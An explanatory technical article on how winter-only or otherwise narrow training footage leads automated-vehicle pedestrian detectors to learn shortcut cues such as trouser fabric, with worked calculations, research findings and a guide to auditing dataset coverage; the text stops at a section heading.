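# How skewed training data makes vehicle perception fail, and how to find such failures

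## What the failure is and where the seasonal examples come from

An automated vehicle senses the road with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Its perception system is the software that turns those readings into a list of the people, vehicles and other objects nearby. The learned part of that software, the detector, is a neural network that marks each object in the sensor data and names its class, such as pedestrian, car or stop sign. Engineers train the network by adjusting it on many recorded examples until its output agrees with the correct answers, rather than by writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. What it can recognise therefore depends heavily on what those recordings contain.

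If a company records street footage in the north-eastern United States only between November and March, almost nobody in the footage will have bare legs and most of the trees will have no leaves. A detector that works well on this footage may do worse in July. Engineers call this difference between the conditions of collection and use a distribution shift. A lecturer in an MIT OpenCourseWare course gave a similar example of a model that learns from data on Cambridge and starts to fail once there is snow on the ground.

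### How engineers train and score a detector

The correct answers come from human annotators, who go through recorded video frame by frame, draw a box around every object and attach a class name to it. *Autonomous Safety in Sight* (2020), an article in the software company Ansys' magazine, estimates that labelling one hour of driving footage takes about 800 hours of labour. That estimate may be too high, because the article promotes a tool that works without labels. The article also reports that a test car with five cameras produces more than 24 terabytes of data a day. Companies therefore label a small fraction of what they record, and someone has to choose which footage to label.

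The network takes in each image as a grid of numbers and passes them through layers of arithmetic that respond to edges, colours and textures. The last layer outputs boxes, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Engineers pick a confidence threshold and discard every box below it. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians and the threshold is 0.5. If 940 of them have a matching box that scores at least 0.5, the detector has missed 60, a miss rate of 6%.

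A false positive is a box around something that is not there. In his 2020 blog post *Perception Metrics (Metrics Episode 9)*, Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who co-founded the testing firm Edge Case Research, gave the example of pavement cracks that look like an obstacle and cause a panic stop. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 would recover some of the 60 missed pedestrians but add false positives, so a miss rate means little without the threshold or the number of false positives per image. A detector can also mislabel what it finds. If it draws a box around a person and labels it "bush", that still counts as a miss for the pedestrian class.

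Engineers divide their labelled data into three sets. They fit the network on the training set, use the validation set to choose between versions and settings, and keep the test set for the final measurement. Separate sets help them catch a network that has memorised its training images and does badly on new ones, but they don't reveal a gap that all three sets share.

A little algebra makes this plain. Let $p$ be the share of pedestrians with bare legs, $m_1$ the detector's miss rate on them, and $m_0$ its miss rate on everyone else. The overall miss rate is

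$$m = (1-p)\,m_0 + p\,m_1.$$

Suppose $m_0$ is 5% and $m_1$ is 60%. If engineers record in winter and split the data at random, $p$ is close to zero in the training, validation and test sets, so they measure a miss rate of about 5%. They would measure about 5% even if $m_1$ were 100%. If three in ten pedestrians have bare legs in July, the same detector misses 21.5% of people. Labelling more winter footage makes the 5% estimate more precise but no closer to the summer figure. Koopman made the same point when he warned of biases in both training and validation data "that never occurred to anyone to notice".

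A moving car gets many looks at each person, and tracking software can bridge a frame in which the detector fails. Nine detections out of ten may therefore be enough if the misses fall at random, an assumption Koopman points out in *Perception Metrics (Metrics Episode 9)*. If someone's clothing causes the miss, the cause is present in every frame, so the detector may miss that person repeatedly.

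### What Koopman means by an edge case

The seasonal examples come from Koopman and depend on an unusual definition of "edge case". Engineers usually use the term for something extreme or rare, and Koopman once used it in roughly that way. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) described edge cases as surprises, things designers had not thought of. He worried that there might be too many kinds of surprise for testing to find. Suppose a vehicle meets one unsafe surprise per million miles and a test fleet drives a billion miles. If there are only 100 kinds of surprise, the fleet meets each kind about ten times and engineers can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the fleet meets only about 1% of them, and fixing those increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to just 1.01 million.

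By 2026, Koopman no longer defined edge cases by how rare people find them. In his slides *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman (2026) defines an edge case as "something insufficiently addressed in training". He gives the fuller argument in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, an essay from the same year. He asks the reader to picture training data as points on a plane, with one cluster from dry days and another from wet ones. A damp road after the rain has stopped falls between the clusters, and the system may treat it arbitrarily as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen or flooded road lies far outside both, and the training data give no basis for any response.

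Other gaps arise because an event is too rare to have appeared in the data. Koopman compares this to a lottery. A million Powerball tickets sound like plenty of data, but at odds of 1 in 292,201,338 they will almost certainly not include a grand prize. Still other gaps involve combinations of ordinary things, such as a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign. If a person is resting a hand on a fixed signpost, the car should stop and then drive on once the person has crossed. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign on a loose pole, the car must stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round.

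He also includes common things that happened to be missing where and when the data was recorded. His winter examples are shorts, ice cream trucks and deciduous trees in leaf, and his summer example is heavy parkas. He adds high-visibility vests, which are missing from the training data if the recording avoided construction zones. The season in each example seems to be the season of recording. Shorts are an edge case for a detector trained on data recorded in winter, even though many people wear them in July.

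The industry tends to describe edge cases differently. An interviewee in Tech Brew (2026) spoke of an edge case as something that had not happened before or that no sensor had captured, and called it a "very unique situation". With 100,000 surprises to find, there is little hope of recording every rare event by driving, but a fleet that records through one ordinary summer will pick up thousands of people in shorts. The seasonal gap is cheap to fill if a company knows about it; otherwise, the risk of failure begins with the first warm week. Koopman is more pessimistic about edge cases in general. He doubts that anyone can collect them all, warns that retraining on a known one sometimes fails, and devotes much of the essay to remote human operators as the fallback.

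Koopman holds that, equipment defects aside, any mistake an automated vehicle makes is by definition an edge case, though he grants that some readers will object. This rule is useful for assigning responsibility, because it stops a company from dismissing a failure as a freak event. But it doesn't explain the failure. If every miss counts as proof of too little training, calling a missed pedestrian an edge case only repeats that the detector missed the pedestrian. To learn the cause, somebody has to search the training data for the suspected gap, or fill the gap, retrain the detector and see whether the misses stop.

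### How good the evidence is for the shorts and the yellow vest

Koopman and Edge Case Research were showing perception failures in public well before their examples involved clothing. The NASA slides of October 2018 show a detector missing a cyclist, a person beside a light pole and another in front of a dark vehicle, and reporting a lane marking as an object. The abstract of Koopman's February 2019 keynote, *Edge Cases and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, has no clothing example either. It describes Hologram, the firm's tool for exposing such misses by adding slight noise to video. According to IoT Evolution World's *Edge Case Research and Kaarta Accelerate Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a company announcement, Hologram found cases in footage of downtown Pittsburgh where "leading pedestrian-detection algorithms" lost track of people crossing the street. The announcement neither names the algorithms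 nor suggests that clothing played a part.

The yellow vest example comes from the article on Edge Case Research in the first 2020 issue of the Ansys magazine. A detector that had been finding pedestrians correctly along a city street failed to detect a worker at a construction site. The article states without qualification that this happened because the training data contained no reference for the worker's neon yellow vest. It does not identify the detector or the dataset, and it does not report a miss rate. It also does not describe any search of the training data, which is the minimum needed to establish what the data lacked.

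Koopman returned to the subject in a 2026 footnote, writing that his team had found this type of failure in an early perception system, which "had apparently not been trained in rain or in construction zones" and so had trouble with people in bright yellow clothing. "Apparently" indicates that the team inferred the cause, whereas the magazine had presented it as known. In the main text, Koopman suggests that such a system learns to classify anything yellow as a road sign, which is a hypothesis about what happens inside the network. The article and the footnote probably describe the same finding, since Koopman was the firm's chief technology officer in 2020, but neither refers to the other.

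There is little reason to doubt that at least one detector had trouble with at least one person in yellow. The explanation is plausible but untested. Besides wearing a vest, a worker on a building site may differ from a pedestrian on a pavement by wearing a helmet, crouching, or being behind barriers or in front of machinery. Any of these could have caused the miss. Later work suggests that the general worry is sound. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reported related trouble with automatic emergency braking, though its results don't show what was in any system's training data.

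The bare-legs example is less well documented. It appears to have been first written down in Koopman's *Perception Metrics (Metrics Episode 9)*, posted on 6 December 2020. A spoken version may be slightly older, because Edge Case Research had been running a podcast that year, Koopman's *Self Driving Car Safety Series* (2020), with episodes on metrics. In the post, Koopman introduces it as "an example we've seen". He says that nobody wears shorts outdoors in the north-eastern United States in cool weather, so a system trained on data from those months learns to treat anything tan or brown that rises from the ground, with a patch of green above it, as a bush or a tree. In summer, the same shapes and colours might be a person in shorts and a green shirt.

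People who retell this example tend to leave out that the shirt has to be green. The example combines bare legs with a leaf-coloured top, so it gives no reason to expect trouble with shorts and a white T-shirt. They also tend to leave out that it is unclear what "seen" covers. Koopman may have watched a detector label a person as a bush, or he may have noticed the gap in the data and inferred what "might be" misread. He names no model or dataset and gives no count of missed people. Neither Koopman, the firm nor Ansys published a measurement for either clothing example. Both examples illustrate the mechanism well, but other evidence has to establish it.

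### Three kinds of gap, and how a poor signal differs

Bare legs are a missing attribute, meaning that the training data contain plenty of pedestrians but lack one property that some pedestrians have. Koopman's 2026 slides list "people dressed in yellow" under this heading, along with a pedestrian who is standing upright while moving at 20 miles an hour.

Leafless trees are a background state missing from summer recordings, so a detector trained only on those recordings has no examples of people among bare trunks and branches. It could conceivably mistake a thin trunk for a person, or miss a person's legs among the trunks. Koopman lists only the reverse case, in which winter recordings lack leaves, and he reports no failure from it. His 2018 slides give some sign that surroundings can matter this much, since the people a detector missed were standing beside a light pole and in front of a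 dark vehicle.

A car lying on its side after a crash may have ordinary paint and an ordinary background, but the camera faces its roof or underbody, where the training images had doors and windows. This is a known object in a presentation missing from the training data. Koopman's examples are a person who has fallen into the roadway and a person carrying a bicycle instead of riding it. Recording all year round would supply bare legs and bare trees, but it would add few overturned cars because they are rare in every month.

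In all of these cases the picture can be perfectly clear, and a human would spot the object at once. Rain on a lens is a different problem, because the sensor delivers less information. *ACDC* (2021), which presents a labelled driving dataset for adverse conditions, notes that bad weather can make whole regions of an image indiscernible even to people. *Automated Driving in Winter Conditions*, a piece in the newsletter Changing Lanes, treats the two problems separately. Precipitation takes information out of the camera image and leaves lidar data with speckle and missing points. Winter also brings behaviour, such as people pushing a car out of a snowbank, that will be unfamiliar to a system if its training data never included it. More training data can help with unfamiliar behaviour, but it cannot restore what a water drop has hidden. For that, a vehicle needs a clean lens or a sensor such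 as radar, which precipitation hardly affects.

The boundary between a degraded signal and a faulty detector is not always clear. *Putting image manipulations in context* (Pezzementi, Tabor, Yim et al., 2018) tested several person detectors on images with added blur or haze. In the worst examples for one detector, MS-CNN, engineers would have had to accept 1,000 to 100,000 times as many false positives per image to keep detecting the person under moderate blur or haze. Some of the changes that made detection collapse were barely perceptible to people. The signal was worse in these images, but the person could still be found, so part of the fault lay with the detector.

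Rain can blur the camera's view of pedestrians and also change how they look, for example when they put on yellow raincoats. A higher miss rate on wet days therefore does not by itself show whether the cause is the camera signal or the detector and its training data. Reviewing the missed frames helps distinguish them, because the signal is the more likely cause if annotators cannot find the person either, and the detector and its training data are more likely if they find the person easily.

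## How a detector learns the wrong cue from narrow data

A detector is trained only to give right answers on the recorded examples. When the recordings are narrow, there are usually several ways to do that, and some of them stop working when the season changes.

### Why training rewards any cue that predicts the label

A neural network contains millions of adjustable numbers called weights. For each training example, a formula called the loss measures the network's error as a single number. Classification usually uses cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. When the correct class is "person", the loss is about 0.01 if the network gave that class a probability of 0.99, and about 2.5 if it gave 0.08. The training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this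 many thousands of times.

The average loss does not reflect why an answer was right or how much a wrong one matters. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the car-parts maker Bosch, notes that standard losses weight every example equally. Cross-entropy, for example, treats mistaking a person for road the same as mistaking a bus for a truck.

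The effect on a single weight is easy to follow. Suppose a detector examines one candidate box in the image and checks its lower half for unbroken trouser fabric. Let $x$ be +1 if the fabric is there and −1 if it isn't. Let $y$ be 1 for a person and 0 for background, and let $p$ be the detector's current probability that the box holds a person. With cross-entropy, one training step changes the weight $w$ on this cue by

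$$\Delta w = \eta\,(y-p)\,x,$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. A person in trousers raises $w$, because $y-p$ and $x$ are both positive. A background box without fabric also raises it, because both are negative. Only a person without long trousers, or a background box with something like trouser fabric in it, such as an awning, lowers $w$. Winter footage contains very few of either, so the weight climbs.

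A counterexample would move the weight much further, and in the opposite direction. If the detector gives a person in shorts a probability of 0.08, that box moves the weight by 0.92$\eta$, while a person in trousers scored at 0.999 moves it by 0.001$\eta$. But this can only happen if the training set includes a person in shorts, and labelling more winter footage adds boxes that already fit the cue.

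*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave this kind of cue its current name, "shortcut", defined as a decision rule that does well on standard tests and fails under more demanding conditions. The paper also notes that a network trained with cross-entropy tends to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. The formula above shows why. When the trouser cue has brought $p$ close to $y$, the factor $y-p$ is close to zero for every other cue as well, so little error remains from which the network could learn about heads, arms or the way people walk.

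### A worked example with trousers

A calculation with invented figures shows how heavily a detector can rely on the wrong cue. Suppose a detector uses only two cues, an upright shape and unbroken trouser fabric. The upright shape appears in 90% of boxes that contain a person and 5% of background boxes. Because engineers recorded the training data in winter, the trouser fabric appears in 99.5% of person boxes and 2% of background boxes. Assume that the cues are independent within each class and that, before the detector looks at a box, the box is equally likely to contain a person or background.

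Each cue's evidence is the ratio between how often it occurs in people and how often it occurs in background. Taking logarithms turns these ratios into log-odds, which can be added. A clear upright shape contributes

$$\ln\frac{0.90}{0.05} = 2.89.$$

For a person in shorts, the other cue is the absence of trouser fabric, which holds for 0.5% of people and 98% of background boxes:

$$\ln\frac{0.005}{0.98} = -5.28.$$

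The sum is −2.39, which corresponds to a probability of about 8%. Now suppose the engineers had recorded across the seasons, so that only 60% of the people in the training data wore long trousers. The absence of fabric then contributes $\ln(0.40/0.98)$, or −0.90. The sum rises to 1.99 and the probability to about 88%. The same arithmetic gives the detector's probability for other people:

| What the box contains | Trained in winter | Trained across seasons |
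|---|---|---|
| Upright person in long trousers | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Upright person in shorts | 8% | 88% |
| Crouching person in long trousers | 84% | 76% |
| Crouching person in shorts | under 0.1% | 4% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the winter detector's decision depends only on whether a person is wearing trousers. It detects a crouching person in trousers and misses an upright one in shorts. It would miss only 0.5% of people in a winter test set, but 40% in July if four in ten people wear shorts then.

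In the same calculation, the upright person in shorts reaches the break-even point of 50% once about 5.4% of the people in the training data aren't wearing long trousers. By this estimate, a modest amount of summer footage would be enough, but adding it doesn't always correct a real network so easily.

### How a neural network differs from this calculation

Some of the differences make a real detector safer than the example. It uses many more than two cues, and its evidence for a human shape may be much stronger than a 90% to 5% split. It can also combine cues in ways that addition can't, for instance by ignoring bare legs when a head and shoulders appear above them. The 8% therefore illustrates the mechanism but doesn't estimate what a commercial detector would do.

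Real images also contain far more background boxes than people, which lowers every score. At a ratio of ten to one, the starting odds subtract 2.30 from every sum, and even the detector trained across the seasons would give the upright person in shorts only 42%. A network's score may also mislead anyone who reads it as a probability. Abrecht and colleagues warn that confidence scores are typically poorly calibrated, and that calibration gets worse on inputs unlike the training data.

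A network learns its own cues from pixels, without being told to look for trousers, and it tends to rely on some kinds of cue more than others. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that classify a picture of a cat as an elephant when the cat has an elephant's skin texture. Such a network could easily learn a cue based on fabric.

The log-odds calculation weighs each cue by how well it predicts the label. Networks also respond to how easily they can extract a cue, which *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls its availability. Its theoretical analysis finds that a bias towards available cues is inevitable in a network with one hidden nonlinear layer, but not in a linear one. In naturalistic image datasets, common vision networks relied on incidental cues more than the statistics alone would justify. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found in experiments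 that a misleading label became more available the more closely it matched the true one. If that carries over to street scenes, narrow footage would make a seasonal cue both more predictive and easier to learn.

### A learned cue and a response that training left open

The winter detector's training data include many upright objects without trousers, such as poles, tree trunks and postboxes. With equal numbers of person and background boxes, more than nine in ten of the upright boxes without trousers are background. The detector therefore learns to treat missing trousers as evidence that a box does not contain a person.

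Suppose another input measures how much neon yellow a box contains, and neon yellow appears nowhere in the training data. The input is zero in every training image, so the update for its weight is $\eta(y-p)\times 0$ and the weight never changes. The detector's response to a neon yellow vest then depends on the weight's initial value.

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, proved a general version of this for logistic regression, the one-layer model that adds up weighted cues. They assume that the training inputs vary in only some of the possible directions, which together form a subspace $W$. Training from initial weights $w_{\text{init}}$ then ends at

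$$\hat{w} = w^{*} + \operatorname{proj}_{W^{\perp}} w_{\text{init}}.$$

The term $w^{*}$ depends only on the training data. The other term is the part of the initial weights orthogonal to all of those data. It contributes nothing for an input inside $W$, so the answer depends on the initial weights only for inputs outside $W$.

This distinction separates the two explanations of why the detector missed the construction worker. If the training data simply lacked neon yellow, as the Ansys magazine said, they did not determine how the detector would respond to it. Koopman's road-sign explanation requires that the data included yellow signs, from which the detector learned to treat yellow as evidence that an object is not a person. His bush example also involves a learned cue.

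To check whether a detector learned from its training data that yellow means a sign, engineers could train several copies from different initial weights. If it did, the copies should all make the same mistake. If the data didn't determine the response to yellow, the copies are more likely to disagree. Abrecht and colleagues describe this kind of hidden disagreement, in which two networks perform equally well on their training objective but have completely different weaknesses. The test isn't conclusive for deep networks, because copies with the same design may share a mistake for other reasons.

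A real person in shorts probably fits both categories. The shape resembles things the detector has learned to reject, and the exact pattern of skin and cloth may not resemble anything in the winter footage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that natural changes in data rarely fit only one category.

### How researchers demonstrated shortcuts

For decades, people illustrated this problem with a story that *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay, concludes probably never happened. In the story, an army trains a network to find tanks in photographs. The network seems to work perfectly, but then somebody notices that all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so it has learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks. The essay collects versions going back to 1992, and they contradict one another. In some, the network detects clouds; in another, the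 angle of the shadows; and in another, a difference in how a laboratory developed the film. The essay suggests that the story grew out of a speculative question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s.

The same essay corrects a newer story about a network that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture. The network was real, but researchers had trained it badly on purpose to test whether people would notice. Documented experiments show the same kind of failure, so neither story is needed as evidence.

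*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) opens with three photographs of cows. A commercial recognition service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. Three pictures are weak evidence, so the researchers turned to camera traps, fixed cameras that take photographs when something warm or moving passes. They trained networks on pictures from ten of 20 sites in the American Southwest, then tested the networks on pictures taken at those ten sites on other days and at nine sites that were not in the training data.

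A network that identified the animal from the full picture was wrong 19.06% of the time at the familiar sites and 41.04% at the new ones, although the region was the same and the mix of species was similar overall. More pictures from the same sites hardly helped. In a separate test, using all the training pictures from each site instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy at new sites from 80.6% to 83.4%.

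When the researchers cropped each picture to the animal, which removes most of the background, the error still rose from 8.14% to 19.56% at new sites. Lighting, cameras and viewing angles also differed at those sites, and any of these could have contributed. The experiment therefore doesn't quite establish that the network recognised animals by their background.

At new sites, performance fell less for finding animals than for naming them. The detectors' mean average precision, a score that combines missed objects and false positives over all thresholds, fell from about 77% to about 71%. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers counted the most confident detection in each short burst of frames. This is encouraging for vehicles, which also see several frames of each person, but a vehicle must also name what it finds. Beery and colleagues alternated training and test days because vegetation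 and animal populations changed with the seasons, which made the task harder when the pictures were split at a single date. Researchers still use their pictures, for example in *WildIng* (2026), which tests how well animal recognition carries over between Africa and the United States.

Researchers can isolate the effect of the background by controlling it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new scenes. In the training set, they placed 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images in the resulting dataset, Waterbirds, show a waterbird on land.

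The researchers trained a standard network to minimise average loss and measured its accuracy on each combination of bird and background. Average accuracy on new images was 97.3%, with each combination weighted by its share of the training data. Accuracy on the worst combination was 60.0%, but that combination was too rare to lower the average much.

The network had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It seems to have memorised these exceptions while still relying on the background cue. When the researchers stopped training after a single pass through the data, leaving less opportunity to memorise, average accuracy was still 93.8% but worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7%. The trouser calculation suggested that a detector would break even with about 5% counterexamples. The Waterbirds dataset had that proportion among its waterbird images, but it wasn't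 enough for reliable recognition.

Having more examples of the rare case doesn't guarantee a correction either. Sagawa and colleagues also trained a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare. The training set of 162,770 images included 1,387 of blond men. Average accuracy was 94.8%, but accuracy on the worst group was 41.1%. Special training methods raise worst-group accuracy considerably, though *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) found that it fell again for most of the methods compared when the mix of bird species within the rare groups changed.

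Geirhos and colleagues illustrated the problem with simple images of stars and moons. In their training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network easily classified new images with the same arrangement, but it did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared in other positions. Shape, position, and the number of white pixels all distinguished the training images equally well, since the moons were smaller. Shape is the right cue only because people expect it to be. The network's design also affected which cue it learned, because a convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over an image, could not have used position in this way.

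### Whether large-scale pretraining removes the problem

Most developers now start with a vision network pretrained on a large, varied collection of images, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on their own data. Web photographs presumably include many people in shorts, so it is reasonable to hope that a network pretrained on such photographs will not mistake these people for background after fine-tuning on driving footage from a single winter.

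Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that shortcuts don't disappear when a dataset grows by a few orders of magnitude, because large collections have systematic biases too. Beery's and Sagawa's networks had started from pretrained weights, although the pretraining was small by later standards.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the question more directly. They compared 55 pretrained networks with 78 trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to see how far a pretrained network's accuracy on unfamiliar data exceeds what its accuracy on familiar data would predict. On sketches of the same objects, some pretrained networks did much better than predicted. On a newer set of photographs that closely resembles ImageNet, none exceeded the prediction by more than 1.80%, even though the largest had a billion weights and had learned from two billion captioned images.

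Researchers tinted photographs to test when pretraining helps. In one experiment, the tint matched the object's class during training but not in the test. Pretrained networks relied on the tint and did barely better than networks trained from scratch. In another, the tint appeared only in the test, and pretraining helped substantially. The researchers' rule of thumb is that pretraining helps with inputs unlike anything in the developer's own data but does not correct a misleading pattern within that data.

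Pretraining should therefore help most in cases where the winter footage did not determine how the detector should respond. It offers much less protection if fine-tuning teaches the detector to rely on trousers to recognise people. The choice of fine-tuning data may matter more than its quantity. In the same study, a pretrained hair-colour classifier fine-tuned on 64 carefully balanced photographs was more robust than one fine-tuned on all of CelebA.

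Researchers can test vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, for reliance on misleading cues without first fine-tuning them on a narrow dataset. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for such cues in the mistakes that one of these models, GPT-4o, made on existing sets of questions. In a typical case, a model given an image of somebody holding an umbrella in sunshine answers that it is raining. For each suspected cue, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without it. They kept the 124 cues that lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points in at least one of three models.

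On the original images, all 15 models tested scored between 15.3% and 37.9%, below the 40.7% that random guessing would achieve. On generated images containing the same cues, the best model reached 51.5%. The models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources.

These results exaggerate how often the problem arises. The researchers built the test from GPT-4o's mistakes, so GPT-4o was bound to do badly on the original images. But models not used in the selection also did badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, scored 27.4% on the original images and 78.8% on ordinary questions. GPT-4o got 11,225 of 55,911 questions wrong, and human reviewers confirmed a misleading cue in 194 of those cases, under 2% of the errors. The true share may be higher, because the reviewers saw only cases that GPT-4o had flagged.

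Warning GPT-4o about misleading features raised its score on the original images from 16% to 42%. Fine-tuning helped more. After training on images that contained some of the cues, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, improved from 35.2% to 78.4% on cues it had not trained on. But its overall performance fell by about 14%, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that models ordinarily succeed partly by relying on shortcuts.

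All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) is one attempt to fix it. Large-scale pretraining probably makes a failure on bare legs less likely, because web photographs show so many bare legs. The evidence that pretraining can't be relied on comes from studies of tinted photographs, hair colour and questions about images. None of these studies measured how often a pretrained vehicle detector misses people in shorts.

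## Listing what the data must contain and counting what it does contain

Pretraining may not make up for narrow footage, so a company has to know what its own footage contains. Before training, engineers can list what the data should contain and then count what it does contain.

### From operating conditions to a list of attributes

The list starts from the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a driving system is supposed to work. A company might specify the streets of Boston at up to 30 miles an hour, all year round, by day and night, in dry weather or rain. This description doesn't mention people or trees, so engineers have to work out what each condition changes in the picture. For "all year round" in Boston, the list needs people in shorts and in parkas, trees with bare branches and with full foliage, and snow piled along the kerb.

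In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (2020), Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues used the example of a car approaching a crossing in Britain. They reasoned that, given the British climate, the data should include people carrying umbrellas or wearing waterproof jackets. They had trained their detector on JAAD, a public video dataset that contained neither.

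Madala and Do, in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, count the type and colour of clothing among a pedestrian's attributes, and warn that engineers can easily overlook an attribute. For the seasonal failures described so far, a first list might look like this:

| Subject | Attribute | Example values |
|---|---|---|
| People | Lower clothing | long trousers, shorts, skirt, long coat |
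| People | Upper clothing | T-shirt, jacket, parka, high-visibility vest |
| People | Colour of upper clothing | dark, white, red, blue, green, yellow |
| People | Headwear | none, cap, hood, helmet |
| People | Carried objects | none, umbrella, bicycle, sign on a pole |
| People | Pose | standing, walking, running, crouching, sitting, lying |
| Vegetation | Leaf state | bare, budding, full leaf, autumn colour |
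| Vegetation | Height | below the knee, up to the waist, above head height |
| Vegetation | Overhang | none, over the pavement, over the road |
| Vegetation | Snow cover | none, partial, full |
| Objects | Orientation | upright, on its side, upside down |
| Objects | Load | none, roof load, bicycle rack, overhanging load |
| Objects | Damage | none, dented, parts missing, burnt |

Each attribute also needs the value "unknown". Without it, annotators will guess at the trousers of somebody standing behind a parked car.

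### How quickly the combinations multiply

Suppose engineers want to cover only lower clothing (4 values), colour (6) and pose (6), in each of the 4 seasons and at 3 light levels (day, dusk and night). That makes 4 × 6 × 6 × 4 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. A dataset with 10,000 labelled pedestrians would average fewer than six per combination, and most of those pedestrians would fall into a few common combinations.

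Software testers who face this problem often settle for pairwise coverage, in which every value of each attribute occurs at least once with every value of each other attribute. If attribute $i$ has $n_i$ values, the number of pairs is

$$\sum_{i<j} n_i n_j = 16+24+24+12+24+24+12+36+18+18 = 208.$$

The number of pairs grows much more slowly than the number of combinations. Adding headwear, with its four values, would raise the number of combinations to 6,912 but the number of pairs only from 208 to 300. Each pedestrian also covers ten of the 208 pairs, such as shorts with summer, shorts with green and green with daylight. Covering all 208 takes at least 36 pedestrians, because there are 36 pairs of colour and pose and each pedestrian can supply only one of them.

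Those 36 people would represent about 2% of the full combinations and cover at most 360 of the 924 possible triples. Koopman's bush example is a triple, since it combines bare legs, a green top, and a season when plants are in leaf. A dataset could cover every pair in that example and still contain nobody who looks like the person Koopman described. It could include shorts in summer (with white shirts), green tops in summer (with trousers), and shorts with green tops (in early spring, among bare trees). Engineers can't record all 924 triples in quantity, but they can add the few that they have a specific reason to think will cause confusion.

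Pairwise coverage also treats one example of each pair as enough. One may be enough for a software test, where a single run can expose a fault, but a network needs many examples to learn from. In the Waterbirds experiment, the network still relied on the background even with 56 examples of waterbirds on land. A team therefore needs a minimum count for each pair, and it should count different people rather than boxes. Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018) point out in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* that the older Caltech dataset has 289,395 pedestrian boxes but only about 2,300 unique people. At that rate, a thousand boxes around people in shorts might represent eight people.

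### Recording dates and places

The easiest part of an audit needs no labels. If the recordings carry dates and GPS positions, engineers can add up the hours of footage by month and place. Temperature is more useful than the date, since people dress differently on a warm October day than on a cold one. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) introduced a collection of mostly German street scenes and reports that it includes both GPS tracks and outside temperature.

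Public datasets vary widely in how much of the year they cover. *Vision meets Robotics*, by Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, reports that KITTI, one of the best-known driving datasets, was recorded on five days between 26 September and 3 October 2011. Braun and colleagues recorded EuroCity Persons in all four seasons and note that clothing ranges from short and light in summer to long and thick in winter. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, by Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023), lists places, weather and lighting but no dates for two large datasets from 2020, BDD100K and nuImages, the latter a supplement to the better-known nuScenes.

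| Dataset | Places | Time of year | Light and weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe and surroundings | Five days in early autumn | Day, dry |
| Cityscapes | 50 cities, mostly in Germany | Spring, summer, autumn | Day, no heavy rain or snow |
| EuroCity Persons | 31 cities in 12 countries | All four seasons | Day and night, dry and wet |
| BDD100K | New York, San Francisco Bay Area and others | No dates in Fernández Llorca and colleagues | Day and night, dry and wet |
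| nuImages | Boston, Singapore | No dates in Fernández Llorca and colleagues | Day and night, dry, wet and snow |

A detector trained only on KITTI would have seen five days of one year. But a dataset that covers "all four seasons" may still not spread them evenly across cities. Braun and colleagues collected 53 hours of footage, an average of 1.7 hours per city, so they can hardly have filmed every city in every season. If they visited Barcelona in summer and Berlin in winter, summer clothes would tend to appear in front of Spanish buildings. NuImages could have a similar problem. Some of it was recorded in Singapore, which is hot all year, so many of the dataset's people in shorts may be on streets where traffic keeps left.

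Dataset descriptions still don't routinely include season. *CROWD* (2026), which presents a worldwide collection of dashcam footage, compares driving datasets by location, hours of video, and day or night. Its table has no column for season, although season appears in the notes for Cityscapes and for CADC, a dataset of winter driving in Ontario.

### What annotators found in six datasets

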